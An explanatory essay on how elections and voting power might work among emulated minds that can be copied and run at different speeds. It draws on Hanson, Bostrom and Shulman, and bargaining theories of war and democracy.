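# Voting and Power in Societies of Emulated Minds

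## What emulated minds are and why they trouble elections

An emulated mind, or em, is a software model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one yet. The idea matters to political theory because modern democracies give each adult one vote, a rule that developed among voters who take nearly two decades to raise and who all live at the same pace. Whoever held an em's file could copy it in moments, run it a thousand times faster or slower than a human brain, and delete it at any time. Ems could also differ in power far more than today's voters do. Writers on the subject ask what elections are for, and whether the weight of a vote should increase with the voter's power.

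The most detailed account of such a society is *The Age of Em* (2016) by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. His earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), describes how to make an emulated mind, or em. Engineers scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, build a working model of each type of cell, and run the full model on a fast parallel computer. The model turns inputs into outputs as the original brain did, so people can talk to it or offer it a job. Hanson asks how a world full of ems would work, leaving aside whether an em would be conscious or would be the same person as the original.

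### Copies, speeds and clans

Copying is exact, so a new copy has the same memories and mental habits as its source, along with any decision the source has already made about how to vote. The two diverge only through what happens to each afterwards.

Running speed is the amount of subjective time an em lives through per unit of calendar time. Hanson calls an em at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em and one at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. This is awkward for elections because the hardware that runs one kilo-em could instead run a thousand ems at human speed, or a million milli-ems. If every running em had one vote, the slowest ems would be the cheapest voters. A milli-em could still vote, since voting takes no more than a subjective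 minute, or almost 17 hours of calendar time.

Many copies would not last the day. Hanson expects most work to be done by "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a workday and that end or retire when the work is over, often after a subjective hour. In his 2012 talk, he describes a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of very short working hours. A registrar would count a thousand voters during those two hours but only one that afternoon.

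All the copies descended from one original human form a clan. Hanson predicts that the thousand most productive clans would earn most of the wages. In the talk, he imagines a few hundred originals with trillions of copies between them. He thinks ems would trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even an identical twin, so clans would borrow money, bargain over pay and take part in politics as single units. Trillions of voters might then vote largely as a few hundred blocs.

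Hanson assumes some of this and infers some of it. He assumes that engineers can emulate brains, copy the results and run them at different speeds. He assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, and, in the talk, that nobody can merge two copies once they have diverged. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He presents this market assumption as an economist's reference point, not a recommendation. The proportional cost is an engineering estimate. He infers the spurs and the political clans by applying ordinary economics and social science to these premises.

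Only a few of these assumptions are needed to create a problem for elections. Cheap, exact copying is enough to cause it, and light regulation lets it continue. A government that controlled copying could prevent the problem, although Hanson thinks such control would take strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance. The unity of clans seems the weakest assumption, because it is a guess about the loyalties of people who have no precedent. But a copy made an hour before voting would agree with its source even without clan loyalty, because it would still hold the opinion its source held when it was copied.

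### How near the technology is

Brain science is a long way from emulating a human mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals such as a nematode worm and the fruit fly; the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The newest map of a male fly's central nervous system has over 166,000 neurons, according to La Nación's *Crearon la versión digital del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), but specialists quoted there caution that a wiring map is static and is not a working brain. In March 2026 a company, Eon Systems, claimed to have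 uploaded a fly, and showed its model moving a virtual body. Carboncopies, a brain-emulation foundation, replied that the field needs careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Lifelike movement is weak evidence of emulation, since a network based on a worm's wiring can also steer a digital fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes. The number of neurons is weak evidence too. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a supercomputer simulation of 86 billion neurons, the human number, but its wiring was derived from diffusion imaging and it left out synaptic plasticity, the changes in connections through which brains learn. Such a model does not reproduce any person's memories or political views. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), by a co-author of the 2025 report, still calls it plausible that a human brain will run on a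 computer within a few decades, though not within a few years.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which it defined as systems with subjective experience, whether ems or AI built in other ways. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of such a mind by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Respondents rated brain simulations the most likely to be capable of experience in principle (88 per cent), but gave them only a 15 per cent chance of coming first, against 50 per cent for machine-learning systems. Caviola and Saad then asked everyone to suppose that a machine-learning system comes first, by 2040. On that assumption, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would have as much capacity to be benefited or harmed as a billion humans. Respondents thought it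 70 per cent likely that a sizable number of digital minds would claim civil rights such as legal personhood or the vote, and expected about 30 per cent of citizens to favour civil rights for them after ten years. In written answers, respondents also noted that it is unclear how many minds there are when one program runs in parallel instances or lies dormant between uses. The sample probably contains too many people who already take digital minds seriously, and all the figures are guesses about something without precedent, but they count against Hanson's assumption that ems arrive while other AI is still weak. The electoral problem would remain if other AI came first, because any mind that can be copied raises it.

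### The dilemma

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman propose that once it becomes possible to "mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause", society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Their proposal covers digital minds in general, and they offer it, like the rest of their propositions, very tentatively.

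Under one person, one vote, every mind's vote counts equally. If people are also free to create minds, a faction can create minds that agree with it, limited only by the hardware it can afford. The side most willing to spend money on creating voters then wins the election. To prevent this, a society has to give up some voting equality or some freedom to create minds.

Human parents already create voters, and some groups have larger families than others. A contributor to a discussion of ems on LessWrong, an online forum, made this comparison and observed that parents may teach children their values but must wait 18 years for them to vote. Children also disagree with their parents. A faction that copied ems could avoid both the wait and the disagreement, but much of this argument depends on the word "reliably" in Bostrom and Shulman's statement. If copies drifted away from their source's politics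 within days, the faction would gain little from making them, unless it made them just before the election.

Among the principles Bostrom and Shulman propose is that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came into existence. This makes it hard to defend refusing copies the vote on the grounds that they are not persons. But Bostrom and Shulman allow that equal moral status need not mean equal treatment in every respect. On their view, copies that someone has mass-produced illegally might face limits on their political power, because such limits would remove a reason for making them. Restricting some votes could therefore help enforce a restriction on copying.

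Each remedy has drawbacks. To regulate the creation of minds, a state must know what runs on privately owned computers, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that this means monitoring them. As a safeguard, they suggest a digital inspector that looks at everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then erases its memory of the inspection. In the LessWrong discussion, another contributor doubted that licensing could be enforced, because copyright law does so little to stop people copying ordinary software. That writer expected either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes, or an illegal underworld of copies that the government brutally suppresses. Changing the voting rule avoids the need to police births, but a new rule must then be chosen. Votes might go only to some copies, or a clan might have to share a fixed number. Hanson judges that one em, one vote works badly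 and that speed-weighted voting, which gives each em votes in proportion to its running speed, seems feasible, although it too requires intrusive monitoring.

### What elections are for

The choice of a replacement depends on what people want from elections in the first place. That was the starting point of *Ideas wanted*, the LessWrong discussion, which opened in 2013 to collect suggestions for work at the Future of Humanity Institute. Its opening post lists features of an idealised democracy and asks which of them could or should exist among ems:

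- It gives the government legitimacy.
- It is fair and egalitarian, since each person has a single vote.
- It aligns the interests of the rulers with those of the ruled.
- It is stable, because powerful groups can generally take power within the system and need not overthrow it.
- It lets ideas about government compete.
- It often leads to market economies, which generate wealth.
- It often leads to welfare states, which increase happiness.
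- It can do without certain kinds of coercion, such as limits on speech, that other systems need in order to last.
- It stops any one group from holding power indefinitely, which can reduce corruption and the private use of public power.

The post's writer did not claim that real democracies achieve all this, and later added that most of the claims are only weakly true. Contributors disputed several of them, arguing that people have found monarchies legitimate too, and that rich countries may be democratic for reasons that have little to do with how they became rich. They also argued that rulers who depend on votes have a motive to shape what voters believe, which can align the interests of rulers and ruled by changing the voters instead of the rulers.

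One rule can serve several of these purposes at once among today's voters because they are so alike, but among ems different purposes can require different rules. For example, suppose a city of 1,000 ems must decide how to spend a budget surplus. Of these, 700 are retired and run at a thousandth of human speed. Another 250 are office workers, who run at a thousand times human speed. The other 50 are guards, who drive full-sized machines at human speed and control all the city's weapons. Each group wants the money for itself.

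If the purpose is fairness between persons, each em gets one vote and the retired win with 700 votes out of 1,000. If the purpose is to align the government with those who live under it, votes might be weighted by subjective time. In one calendar year the workers live through a total of 250,000 subjective years, the guards 50, and the retired about eight months, so a speed-weighted vote gives the surplus to the workers. If the purpose is stability, neither result is safe, because the guards lose both times and are the only group that could seize the money. A stable rule would have to give them enough influence to make an uprising not worth the trouble. That may be well short of full control, but it is far more than the 5 per cent of votes they have under equality or the 0.02 per cent they have under speed weighting.

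### Strength, votes and voting power

The guards' position shows why it helps to distinguish three things that people call "power" in everyday talk. Fighting strength is a faction's ability to get its way by force if politics breaks down. Vote weight is the number of votes a voter or bloc may cast. Voting power is how often a voter or bloc can change the result, which need not be proportional to its vote weight.

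Suppose three clans have 49, 49 and 2 members, every member has one vote, and each clan votes as a bloc. A majority is 51 votes. Any two clans can win together but no clan can win alone, so each clan decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. The clan of 2 therefore has exactly as much voting power as either clan of 49, with about a twenty-fifth as many votes.

If the first clan makes three copies of one member just before the poll, it has 52 of the 103 votes, a majority, and wins whatever the others do. Its vote weight has risen by about 6 per cent, but it has gone from having the same voting power as each of the others to having all of it. Its fighting strength has grown by three ems, who may be gone by the evening.

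## How an election can show who would win a fight

The guards in the city of 1,000 ems could overturn any vote they lost. According to one old theory of elections, people accept a count of votes because it shows who would win if they fought instead. A count that gives the guards 5 per cent of the votes greatly understates their chance of winning a fight, so under this theory they have no reason to accept it.

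### The history of the idea

In ancient Sparta, a candidate's supporters voted by yelling as loudly as they could and clashing their spears against their shields, according to Laurent-Lucchetti, Rohner and Thoenig in *Ethnic Conflict and the Informational Dividend of Democracy*. The noise depended on how many supporters a candidate had and how strongly they felt, so both sides could hear who would probably win a fight.

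The French mathematician Condorcet, best known for arguing that majorities are often right, wrote in 1785 that people had adopted majority rule rather because they wanted peace, and to get it they had to give authority to the side that had the force.

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer, made the point more bluntly in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Law & Liberty's *A Victorian Case for Ordered Liberty* describes the book as a rebuttal of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Stephen saw parliamentary government as a mild form of compulsion, in which people test their strength by counting heads instead of breaking them. The side with the most active support wins, whether or not it is wiser. The minority gives way because it sees that it is a minority, though it may still think it is right.

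Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that a vote lets people find out how a fight would end without having it. He contrasted this with the view that the majority speaks for the whole group, so the minority has a duty to obey. In 1921 the British jurist and politician James Bryce defined democracy as requiring that citizens qualified to vote make up the great bulk of the inhabitants, roughly three-quarters, so that their physical force broadly matches their voting power.

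### Przeworski's minimal democracy

These were mostly passing remarks until 1999, when the political scientist Adam Przeworski used them in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* to defend a deliberately minimal definition of democracy. He counts a country as a democracy if competitive elections choose its rulers, whether or not fairness, welfare and good government follow. He argues that elections would be worth having even if they only prevented bloodshed.

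He begins by supposing that a coin, not necessarily a fair one, decides which of two parties governs. The winner takes the larger share of whatever the government controls, within constitutional limits, and tosses the coin again at the end of the term. The loser could rebel at once, but may do better to wait if it has a good enough chance of winning later. The winner could refuse to toss again, but the loser might then fight. If war would hurt both sides enough, each keeps to the rules because it expects the other to, and nobody has to enforce them.

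The working paper *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), by the Stanford political scientist James Fearon, gives a more exact version. Suppose a party could seize power permanently with probability *q* by fighting, and fighting would destroy a fraction *α* of everything the parties are competing for. Both parties then prefer elections to fighting only if the first party's chance of winning an election is between (1 − *α*)*q* and (1 − *α*)*q* + *α*. For example, if fighting destroys 20 per cent of what is at stake and the first party would win 75 per cent of fights, its chance of winning elections must be between 60 and 80 per cent. Below 60 per cent it would rather fight, and above 80 per cent its rival would. At the same level of destruction, a faction like the guards that would win 95 per cent of fights needs at least a 76 per cent chance of winning elections.

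The coin-toss argument doesn't explain why the parties ever change the government. If both know how a war would end, they could divide the prize in proportion to their strength and leave the same government in place. Przeworski replies that no contract can cover every decision a ruler will face. Whoever makes the remaining decisions can use that control to weaken the other side and then break the contract, so the parties take turns in control. Fearon objects that a lottery could also decide whose turn it is, and could match the military odds more closely than an election does. He calls elections "bizarrely elaborate" if they are only a way of choosing at random.

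But Przeworski also claims that voting can show how strong each side is, which he calls "flexing muscles". If all men are equally strong or equally armed, the distribution of votes is a rough forecast of how a war between the two sides would go. The losers learn that they would probably be beaten, and the winners learn that the losers could still put up a serious fight if the government took too much or cancelled the next election. Fearon's objection has little force against this argument, since a coin toss gives no information about anyone's strength.

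Przeworski himself accepts that votes stop predicting who would win a war once fighting becomes professional and technical. He thinks they still reveal people's passions and interests, and therefore who would rebel and over what. That is useful to a government, but even a government that knew exactly who was angry could misjudge whether they would win.

### How mistaken beliefs cause a war

A simple bargaining model shows why a forecast of who would win a fight could prevent the fight. Two factions, A and B, must divide a prize worth 100. Either can fight for the whole prize, but each would lose 20 in a war, whoever won. Each faction cares only about how much it would end up with on average.

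Suppose each faction believes it would win with probability 0.75. Each then expects 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55 from a war and refuses any settlement that gives it less. The two demands add up to 110. The prize is only 100, so no settlement can satisfy both, even though war would destroy 40 and at least one faction must be wrong about its chances.

Now suppose the factions hold a vote and both conclude from the result that the odds are even. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Any settlement that gives A between 30 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as a war would, and these settlements make up the bargaining range.

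The general condition follows from the same sums. Let the prize be *V*, the costs of war *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, and the chances of winning that each faction assigns to itself *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>. Faction A demands at least *p*<sub>A</sub>*V* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and B demands at least *p*<sub>B</sub>*V* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. War threatens when these demands together exceed *V*, which happens when:

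*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub> > 1 + (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>) / *V*

The two factions' beliefs would add up to 1 if both were correct. Their combined overconfidence can be at most the total cost of war divided by the prize, which here is 40/100, or 0.4. Beliefs of 0.75 each add up to 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1.4.

| A's believed chance | B's believed chance | A's minimum | B's minimum | Shares for A that both would accept |
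|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 55 | 55 | None |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 50 | 50 | Exactly 50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 60 | 0 | 60 to 100 |

A vote can therefore be useful without being precise. In the second row, both factions are still overconfident, but an even split is just enough for each to accept. A vote can also be useful when it shows that the sides are unequal. In the last row, both know that A is much stronger, so they can settle on terms that favour A.

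Under this model, votes must also be more accurate to prevent war when the factions would lose less by fighting. If each faction lost only 5, the limit would fall to 1.1, and beliefs of 0.6 each would be enough to rule out a deal. Ems might lose less in war in at least one respect, because a soldier with a stored copy would lose only the memories formed since the copy was made. The hardware and weapons would still cost money.

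The factions cannot solve the problem just by telling each other how strong they are. A weak faction gains by claiming to be strong, so its opponent has little reason to believe the claim.

War can also start when only one side is uncertain. Suppose A governs and makes B a single offer. B is either strong, with a 0.5 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.2 chance, and A does not know which. A strong B would expect 30 from fighting and a weak B nothing. If A offers 30, B accepts either way and A keeps 70. If A offers nothing, A keeps 100 when B is weak but faces a war when B is strong, from which A expects 30. If A thinks B is strong with probability 0.4, offering nothing gives A an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72. That is more than the 70 A would keep by offering 30, so A offers nothing and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. If a vote revealed B's strength first, A could offer 30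 to a strong B and nothing to a weak one, avoiding war and keeping 88 on average.

A weak B may have good reason to dislike such a vote. If A thought B equally likely to be strong or weak, A would offer 30 to be safe, which a weak B could never have won by force. If a vote exposed its weakness, B would receive nothing. Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues call this lost advantage an informational rent. In their fuller model, one ethnic group governs and does not know how loyal the members of the other group are to their leaders. The ruler holds a free election when it is most uncertain about the opposition, even though it may lose power. Whoever wins can then demand more from the losing group without provoking a war. The election makes peace more likely, but under majority rule it can also make the terms harsher.

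Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight because of a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep it. Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied commitment problems much more than mistaken beliefs, partly because both sides should learn how strong they are during a long war. They argue that this learning may be slow if factions gain from secrecy and their strength keeps changing.

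### Why people who vote might also fight

All of this assumes that votes are evidence of fighting strength. Londregan and Vindigni offer a reason to think so in *Voting as a Credible Threat*. In their model, factions that dislike current policy can threaten violence. Their chances of victory are not common knowledge, which would require every faction to know the odds and to know that the others know them. Their rationality is not common knowledge either. Under these conditions, mutual overconfidence can lead to civil war.

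Rationality matters because joining a rebellion is usually a bad choice for the individual. One extra fighter hardly ever decides a war but may well die in it. If everyone in a faction reasoned this way, its leaders could threaten violence but nobody would turn up. A faction can carry out the threat if its members would fight anyway, out of loyalty, anger or a sense of duty, so its opponents need to know whether they would.

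Voting poses the same problem on a much smaller scale. One vote hardly ever decides an election, and casting it takes time and effort. Londregan and Vindigni argue that people who vote anyway are also "unusually prone" to volunteer for combat. High turnout is therefore evidence that many of a faction's members will make sacrifices for it. An opinion poll is weaker evidence because answering a question takes almost no effort.

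Many people vote who would never fight, but the argument still holds if roughly the same proportion of each faction's voters would. Suppose one party gets 600,000 votes and another gets 400,000. If a tenth of each party's voters would fight, the armies number 60,000 and 40,000, and the election has correctly identified the stronger side. But if a fifth of the smaller party's voters would fight, and still only a tenth of the larger party's, the party that lost the election would have the larger army, with 80,000 soldiers to 60,000.

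If votes work in this way, even an advisory vote can prevent a war. A ruler might hold one, discover that the opposition is stronger than expected and offer it more. The result changes what the factions expect from a war, and that can be enough to make possible a deal they all prefer to fighting.

Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues doubt that plebiscites and other votes that cannot remove the ruler reveal much. Turning out supporters is expensive, and opposition leaders have little reason to pay for it unless they might win office. The earlier example with one uncertain side supports their view. A strong B gets 30 whether it fights or reveals its strength and accepts A's new offer, so it gains nothing by organising a campaign.

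However, that result depends on A being able to make a final offer and keep everything that peace saves. If A and a strong B split the 40 saved, B would get 50 and have a good reason to show its strength. People who vote from loyalty might also turn out without much organising. So an advisory vote is most likely to work where supporters need little persuasion or where the ruler has to share the gains from peace. Otherwise, the opposition's supporters may stay at home, and the ruler may wrongly conclude that the opposition is weak.

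### Elections as a way to coordinate resistance

Fearon thinks elections prevent abuse for a different reason. He starts from a puzzle in theories that rely on the threat of revolt. If citizens can frighten a ruler into holding elections, they could presumably frighten the ruler into governing well, so it is unclear why they bother with elections.

In his model, a ruler receives a fixed sum each period and divides it between the citizens and herself. A citizen loses something by protesting, and the ruler falls if enough citizens protest. When everyone can see how the ruler divides the money, the citizens can control her without elections. They all protest if she cheats any one of them, because each expects that the agreement to protect one another would otherwise collapse. The ruler must still keep enough to make honesty worthwhile. If the sum is 100 and everyone values money next period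 at nine-tenths of money now, keeping 10 every period is worth as much to her as stealing 100 once and losing office. She therefore needs at least 10 each period, which leaves up to 90 for the citizens.

In a large country, each citizen may see only what they receive. The ruler can then cheat people a few at a time, and nobody hears about a protest by one person. Fearon proves that if a protest must reach some minimum size above one person before others notice it, every peaceful outcome of this model is a dictatorship in which the citizens get nothing.

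Elections let citizens combine their separate observations. Each citizen votes against the ruler if they received less than the agreed share, and the published count shows how many others have the same complaint. If the ruler loses and refuses to leave, everyone knows that it is time to rebel. A ruler could cancel the election to avoid this, but everyone would see that too, and it can set off the same rebellion. The citizens can again get as much as when everything was public, and in equilibrium they never have to revolt.

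Elections also help when citizens cannot distinguish theft from bad luck. Suppose a well-behaved ruler's policies fail through bad luck in one period out of ten. Without elections, the citizens have to rebel in every bad period, because otherwise a ruler would steal and blame bad luck. With elections, they can vote the ruler out, and she leaves because she expects a rebellion if she stays. If each rebellion does 20 units of damage, elections spare the citizens an average of 2 units per period.

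In the journal version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2011) considers a ruling faction that controls the army and may prefer to fight after losing an election. Promises to compensate the faction may not be credible. A party system in which today's losers can win later may solve the problem, although voters then have weaker control over the government. This argument is close to Przeworski's, since both rely on the losing side's hope of another turn in office.

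### Where the two accounts disagree

In Londregan and Vindigni's model, factions use an election to learn how strong their opponents are, whereas in Fearon's model, citizens use it to learn when to act together. Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues point out that everyone in Fearon's model already knows how well the opposition can organise, so the government does not hold elections to find out.

The difference matters when a ruler loses narrowly. Suppose she gets 49 per cent of the vote and refuses to leave. If votes measure strength, the sides are almost equal, and she may stay in office by offering the opposition a generous share of the prize. On Fearon's account, people have agreed that a ruler with less than half the votes must go. Even some people who voted for her should join the protest against her, because they may need the same rule to protect them later. So if everyone trusts the count,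 a loss by one vote should bind her as firmly as a loss by millions.

The accounts also differ about an election whose result everyone can already predict. On Londregan and Vindigni's account, cancelling it should not make war more likely, because it would have revealed nothing new about the factions' strength. On Fearon's account, the cancellation is the signal to rebel. Fearon also expects successful resistance in one country to encourage resistance in others. He notes that the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half between 1989 and 1992, too quickly for slow changes in income or culture to be a likely cause. He does not claim that his models explain how the movement spread.

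The strength account predicts that voters who could not affect a war, such as the city's 700 retired ems, add little except noise to an election. They might still be useful in a version of Fearon's model, because they could report that the ruler was cheating them even if others had to rebel. Real elections could serve both purposes, so evidence for one account does not refute the other.

Ems would also change the coordination problem. Fearon notes that a few organised groups might control a ruler without elections, since any one of them could make its protest visible. A few hundred clans could be in that position. They might still choose to hold elections. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2016) argue in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* that elections can arise among elites who face no threat of popular rebellion. But in Fearon's model, a ruler may need to satisfy only the groups that could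 depose her, and can give everyone else nothing. Clans without weapons would then have no protection.

Differences in speed would make mass resistance harder. A coup that took kilo-ems a subjective week would take about ten minutes of calendar time, which a milli-em would experience as just over half a second. Even if every milli-em wanted to defend the election result, none could respond before the coup was over.

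### What makes a vote informative

For an equal vote to show who would win a fight, three conditions must hold at least roughly:

- The voters are similar in strength, so that the side with more voters is usually the stronger side.
- Voting and fighting go together, so that people who turn out for one faction are about as likely to fight for it as people who turn out for another.
- The count is honest, and both sides believe that it is.

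The result must also stay accurate long enough to be useful, and it will not if one side can quickly build a new army.

Human elections are often dishonest. Fearon regards subtle fraud as the main threat to his account, because citizens who disagree about whether a ruler cheated may not rebel together. Marinov and Hyde (2014) argue in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* that reputable foreign observers can help by giving everyone credible information about the count and by discrediting losers who claim fraud without cause. Ems would make election officials' job harder, even if the officials were no less honest, because an accurate register would need the same monitoring of private computers as a limit on copying. A faction could also inflate its support with copies that the register allowed.

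Such copies would break the connection between voting and fighting. A clan that ran a thousand extra copies for the few minutes it takes to vote would show only that it could afford the hardware for those minutes. To fight a war, it would have to keep its soldiers running and armed, perhaps for months. Voting would also reveal less about loyalty. Londregan and Vindigni's argument depends on each voter having little to gain personally from voting. A clan that acts as a unit and controls a third of the votes has a great deal to gain, so its turnout is not evidence that its members would make sacrifices. They might well be willing to fight, but the same could be true of every other clan, and the outcome would then depend mainly on hardware and weapons.

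Ems most severely break the condition that voters are similar in strength. Professional armies have already weakened this condition among humans, as Przeworski acknowledges, and the city's guards are an extreme case. A vote that ignores such differences could even do harm. Suppose faction A has 600 voters and faction B has 400, but each member of B is as strong as six members of A. They are contesting a prize worth 100, and each faction would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. If a faction's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total strength, B's chance is 2,400 out of 3,000, or 0.8. B knows this and demands at least 60. A knows only the election result, so it believes its own chance is 0.6 and demands at least 40. The only deal both would accept gives 60 to B and 40 to A. If B's members were any stronger, no deal would be possible, because A trusts the election result.

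Votes can indicate who would win a fight even if voters are not equally strong. If everyone agreed that a member of B was worth six members of A in a fight, and officials published each group's votes separately, both factions could work out their odds of winning. They could not do so if the ballot were secret and the factions' supporters were mixed together, or if B had weapons that A did not know about.

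## The case for giving more votes to the more powerful

If everyone agreed on how much stronger one voter was than another, a government could count the stronger voter's ballot for more. Supporters of this idea argue that a powerful faction will overthrow any system that gives it much less than it could take by force, and that even the weak are better off if the system gives the faction enough to prevent that. They can hold this view without thinking that powerful people are wiser or more deserving.

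### How a headcount can invite a revolt

Suppose a city has 900 slow ems and 100 fast ems, who must divide a prize worth 100. The fast ems would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. Both sides know this. The fast side expects 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 from a war, so it rejects any share below 70. The slow side expects 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, so it would rather have nothing than fight. Any division that gives the fast side between 70 and 100 leaves both sides at least as well off as a war would.

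Now suppose the city divides the prize in proportion to the number of voters. The fast side gets 10, but would gain 60 on average by revolting. War breaks out because the voting rule produces a division outside the bargaining range, even though both sides have judged the odds correctly, unlike the overconfident factions in the earlier examples.

If each fast em had 21 votes, the fast side would have 2,100 votes out of 3,000 and would get exactly 70. With 81 votes each, it would have 90 per cent of the votes, the same as its chance of winning a war. The slow side would keep 30 under the first rule and 10 under the second. It would get 90 under equal votes, but if they lead to a revolt it can expect −10. The slow side therefore also has a reason to accept unequal votes.

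Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) build a general model of this kind of conflict in *A Theory of Power Wars*. Two players each have a share of military power and a share of political power, and in peacetime each receives its political share of the prize. The cost of war is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the whole prize, and both players learn it before deciding whether to attack. A player attacks if its military share exceeds its political share by more than the cost. In a single period, only the politically under-represented player wants to attack, and the probability of war equals the gap between its two shares. If the city's war costs varied in this way, equal votes would lead to war 80 per cent of the time. Giving each fast em 21 votes would reduce this to 20 per cent, and 81 votes to zero.

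Matching votes to strength prevents war less reliably when the players also care about the future. In the two-period version of the model, a player who wins an indecisive war gains both political and military power, so the stronger player may attack even if its shares of the two already match. Suppose it has 90 per cent of each, the first war is never decisive, and each victory or defeat moves both shares by 5 points. The stronger player then does best to attack whenever war costs less than 8 per cent of one period's prize. Even perfectly chosen voting weights would leave some risk of war, because a strong faction could fight for more favourable ones.

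Herrera and colleagues also studied 325 pairs of neighbouring countries between 1960 and 2011. They measured each country's military power by its share of the pair's troops and its political power by its share of their combined GDP. Conflict was more likely when the gap between the two shares was larger. The odds that a conflict would begin were roughly 8 to 12 times as high with the largest possible gap as with none, depending on the controls. They present these figures only as correlations. GDP is also a doubtful measure of political power, and neighbouring countries do not vote in a common election, so the figures give only weak support to an argument about voting rules.

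### When equal votes can still keep the peace

Przeworski makes a looser claim in *How Democracy Works*, that a group's power within political institutions "cannot diverge too much" from what it could achieve outside them. How far the two can diverge depends largely on how much each side would lose by fighting.

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) studies two states that bargain over territory. Either can attack instead of making or accepting an offer. The risk of war depends on the gap between what each state already has and what it could expect to win by force. If the gap is small compared with the cost of fighting, neither state wants a war and the risk is zero. Even two equally strong states may well fight if one of them holds almost all the territory.

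By the same reasoning, the fast ems would put up with equal votes if their losses from a war were 80 instead of 20. They would then expect only 10 from fighting, which is what a headcount gives them.

Lower stakes can also keep the peace. If the two sides could fight over only 25, the fast side would expect 22.5 − 20 = 2.5 from a war, the same as its share under a headcount. A constitution can lower the stakes of an election by putting most things outside the government's control, and courts can strike down decisions that exceed those limits. But this works only if a faction that won a war would respect the same limits. If the winner could seize everything, the prize of war would still be 100, and the fast side would need to own 67.5 of the 75 that voters couldn't touch to do as well from peace as from war. The constitution would then have to satisfy the strong with property instead of votes.

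The stakes also depend on whether the losers can recover. *How Democracy Works* gives the example of labour laws that weaken trade unions and so reduce their influence over later laws. For the same reason, em factions would probably fight harder over who may own computers than over one year's budget.

A veto is another way to accommodate a powerful group. In 1965 France boycotted the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. The governments settled the crisis in 1966 with a compromise that *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) describes as an informal veto. If a decision harmed a member's vital national interests, the governments would keep negotiating until everyone could accept the result. France got no extra votes, and the smaller members gained the same protection. A veto for the fast ems would stop the slow majority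 from imposing a share of 10, giving both sides a reason to look for a division in the bargaining range. It would also let the fast ems block decisions that nobody was threatening to go to war over.

Finally, the majority can pay the minority not to fight. The slow ems could vote themselves 90, hand over 60 and keep 30, which is far better for them than a war. In Powell's model, bargaining never breaks down if each side knows everything about the other's position, however unequal the two sides are. Herrera and colleagues get a similar result for the last period of their model when the players can bargain under the threat of force. Political power then determines how likely a player is to make the first proposal, and whoever proposes offers the other side just enough to prevent a fight.

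In the city, the fast side would get 70 when the slow side proposed and 100 when it proposed itself. If each side's chance of proposing matched its share of the population, the fast side would average 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 70 = 73. If the chance matched its share of strength, the fast side would average 97. Neither rule causes a war, and the weights only decide who gets most of the 30 within the bargaining range.

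This is a serious problem for the argument from peace, since it means that avoiding war is no reason to prefer one voting rule over another. Supporters of weighted votes can reply that real factions do not know each other's strength so precisely. If the slow side thought the fast side had only a 0.6 chance of winning, it would offer 40, and war would follow. But the city would need the same information to set the weights. If it knew enough to give each fast em 21 votes, it could offer the fast side 70 instead.

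A better reply is that weights may be easier to trust than payments. The slow majority could promise 60 this year and refuse next year, whereas the fast ems could use their extra votes to defend their share. This becomes a disadvantage if the fast ems' strength declines, because they could also use the votes to keep privileges they could no longer win by force. Herrera and colleagues find that bargaining does not always prevent a war in the first period of their two-period model, because the players cannot agree in advance on how they will use the power a war would bring.

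Real armies also raise doubts, because many obey elected governments even though they have most of the weapons and, as *How Democracy Works* points out, are not supposed to have any institutional power. This may be because their leaders cannot count on the soldiers to follow them. If enough fast ems refused to fight an elected government, their side's chance of winning might fall from 0.9 to 0.3. War would then be worth 30 − 20 = 10 to them, and equal votes would be safe. But soldiers may refuse for reasons other than a belief in equal votes. Przeworski wrote in 1999 that he knew of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people more willing to obey the result.

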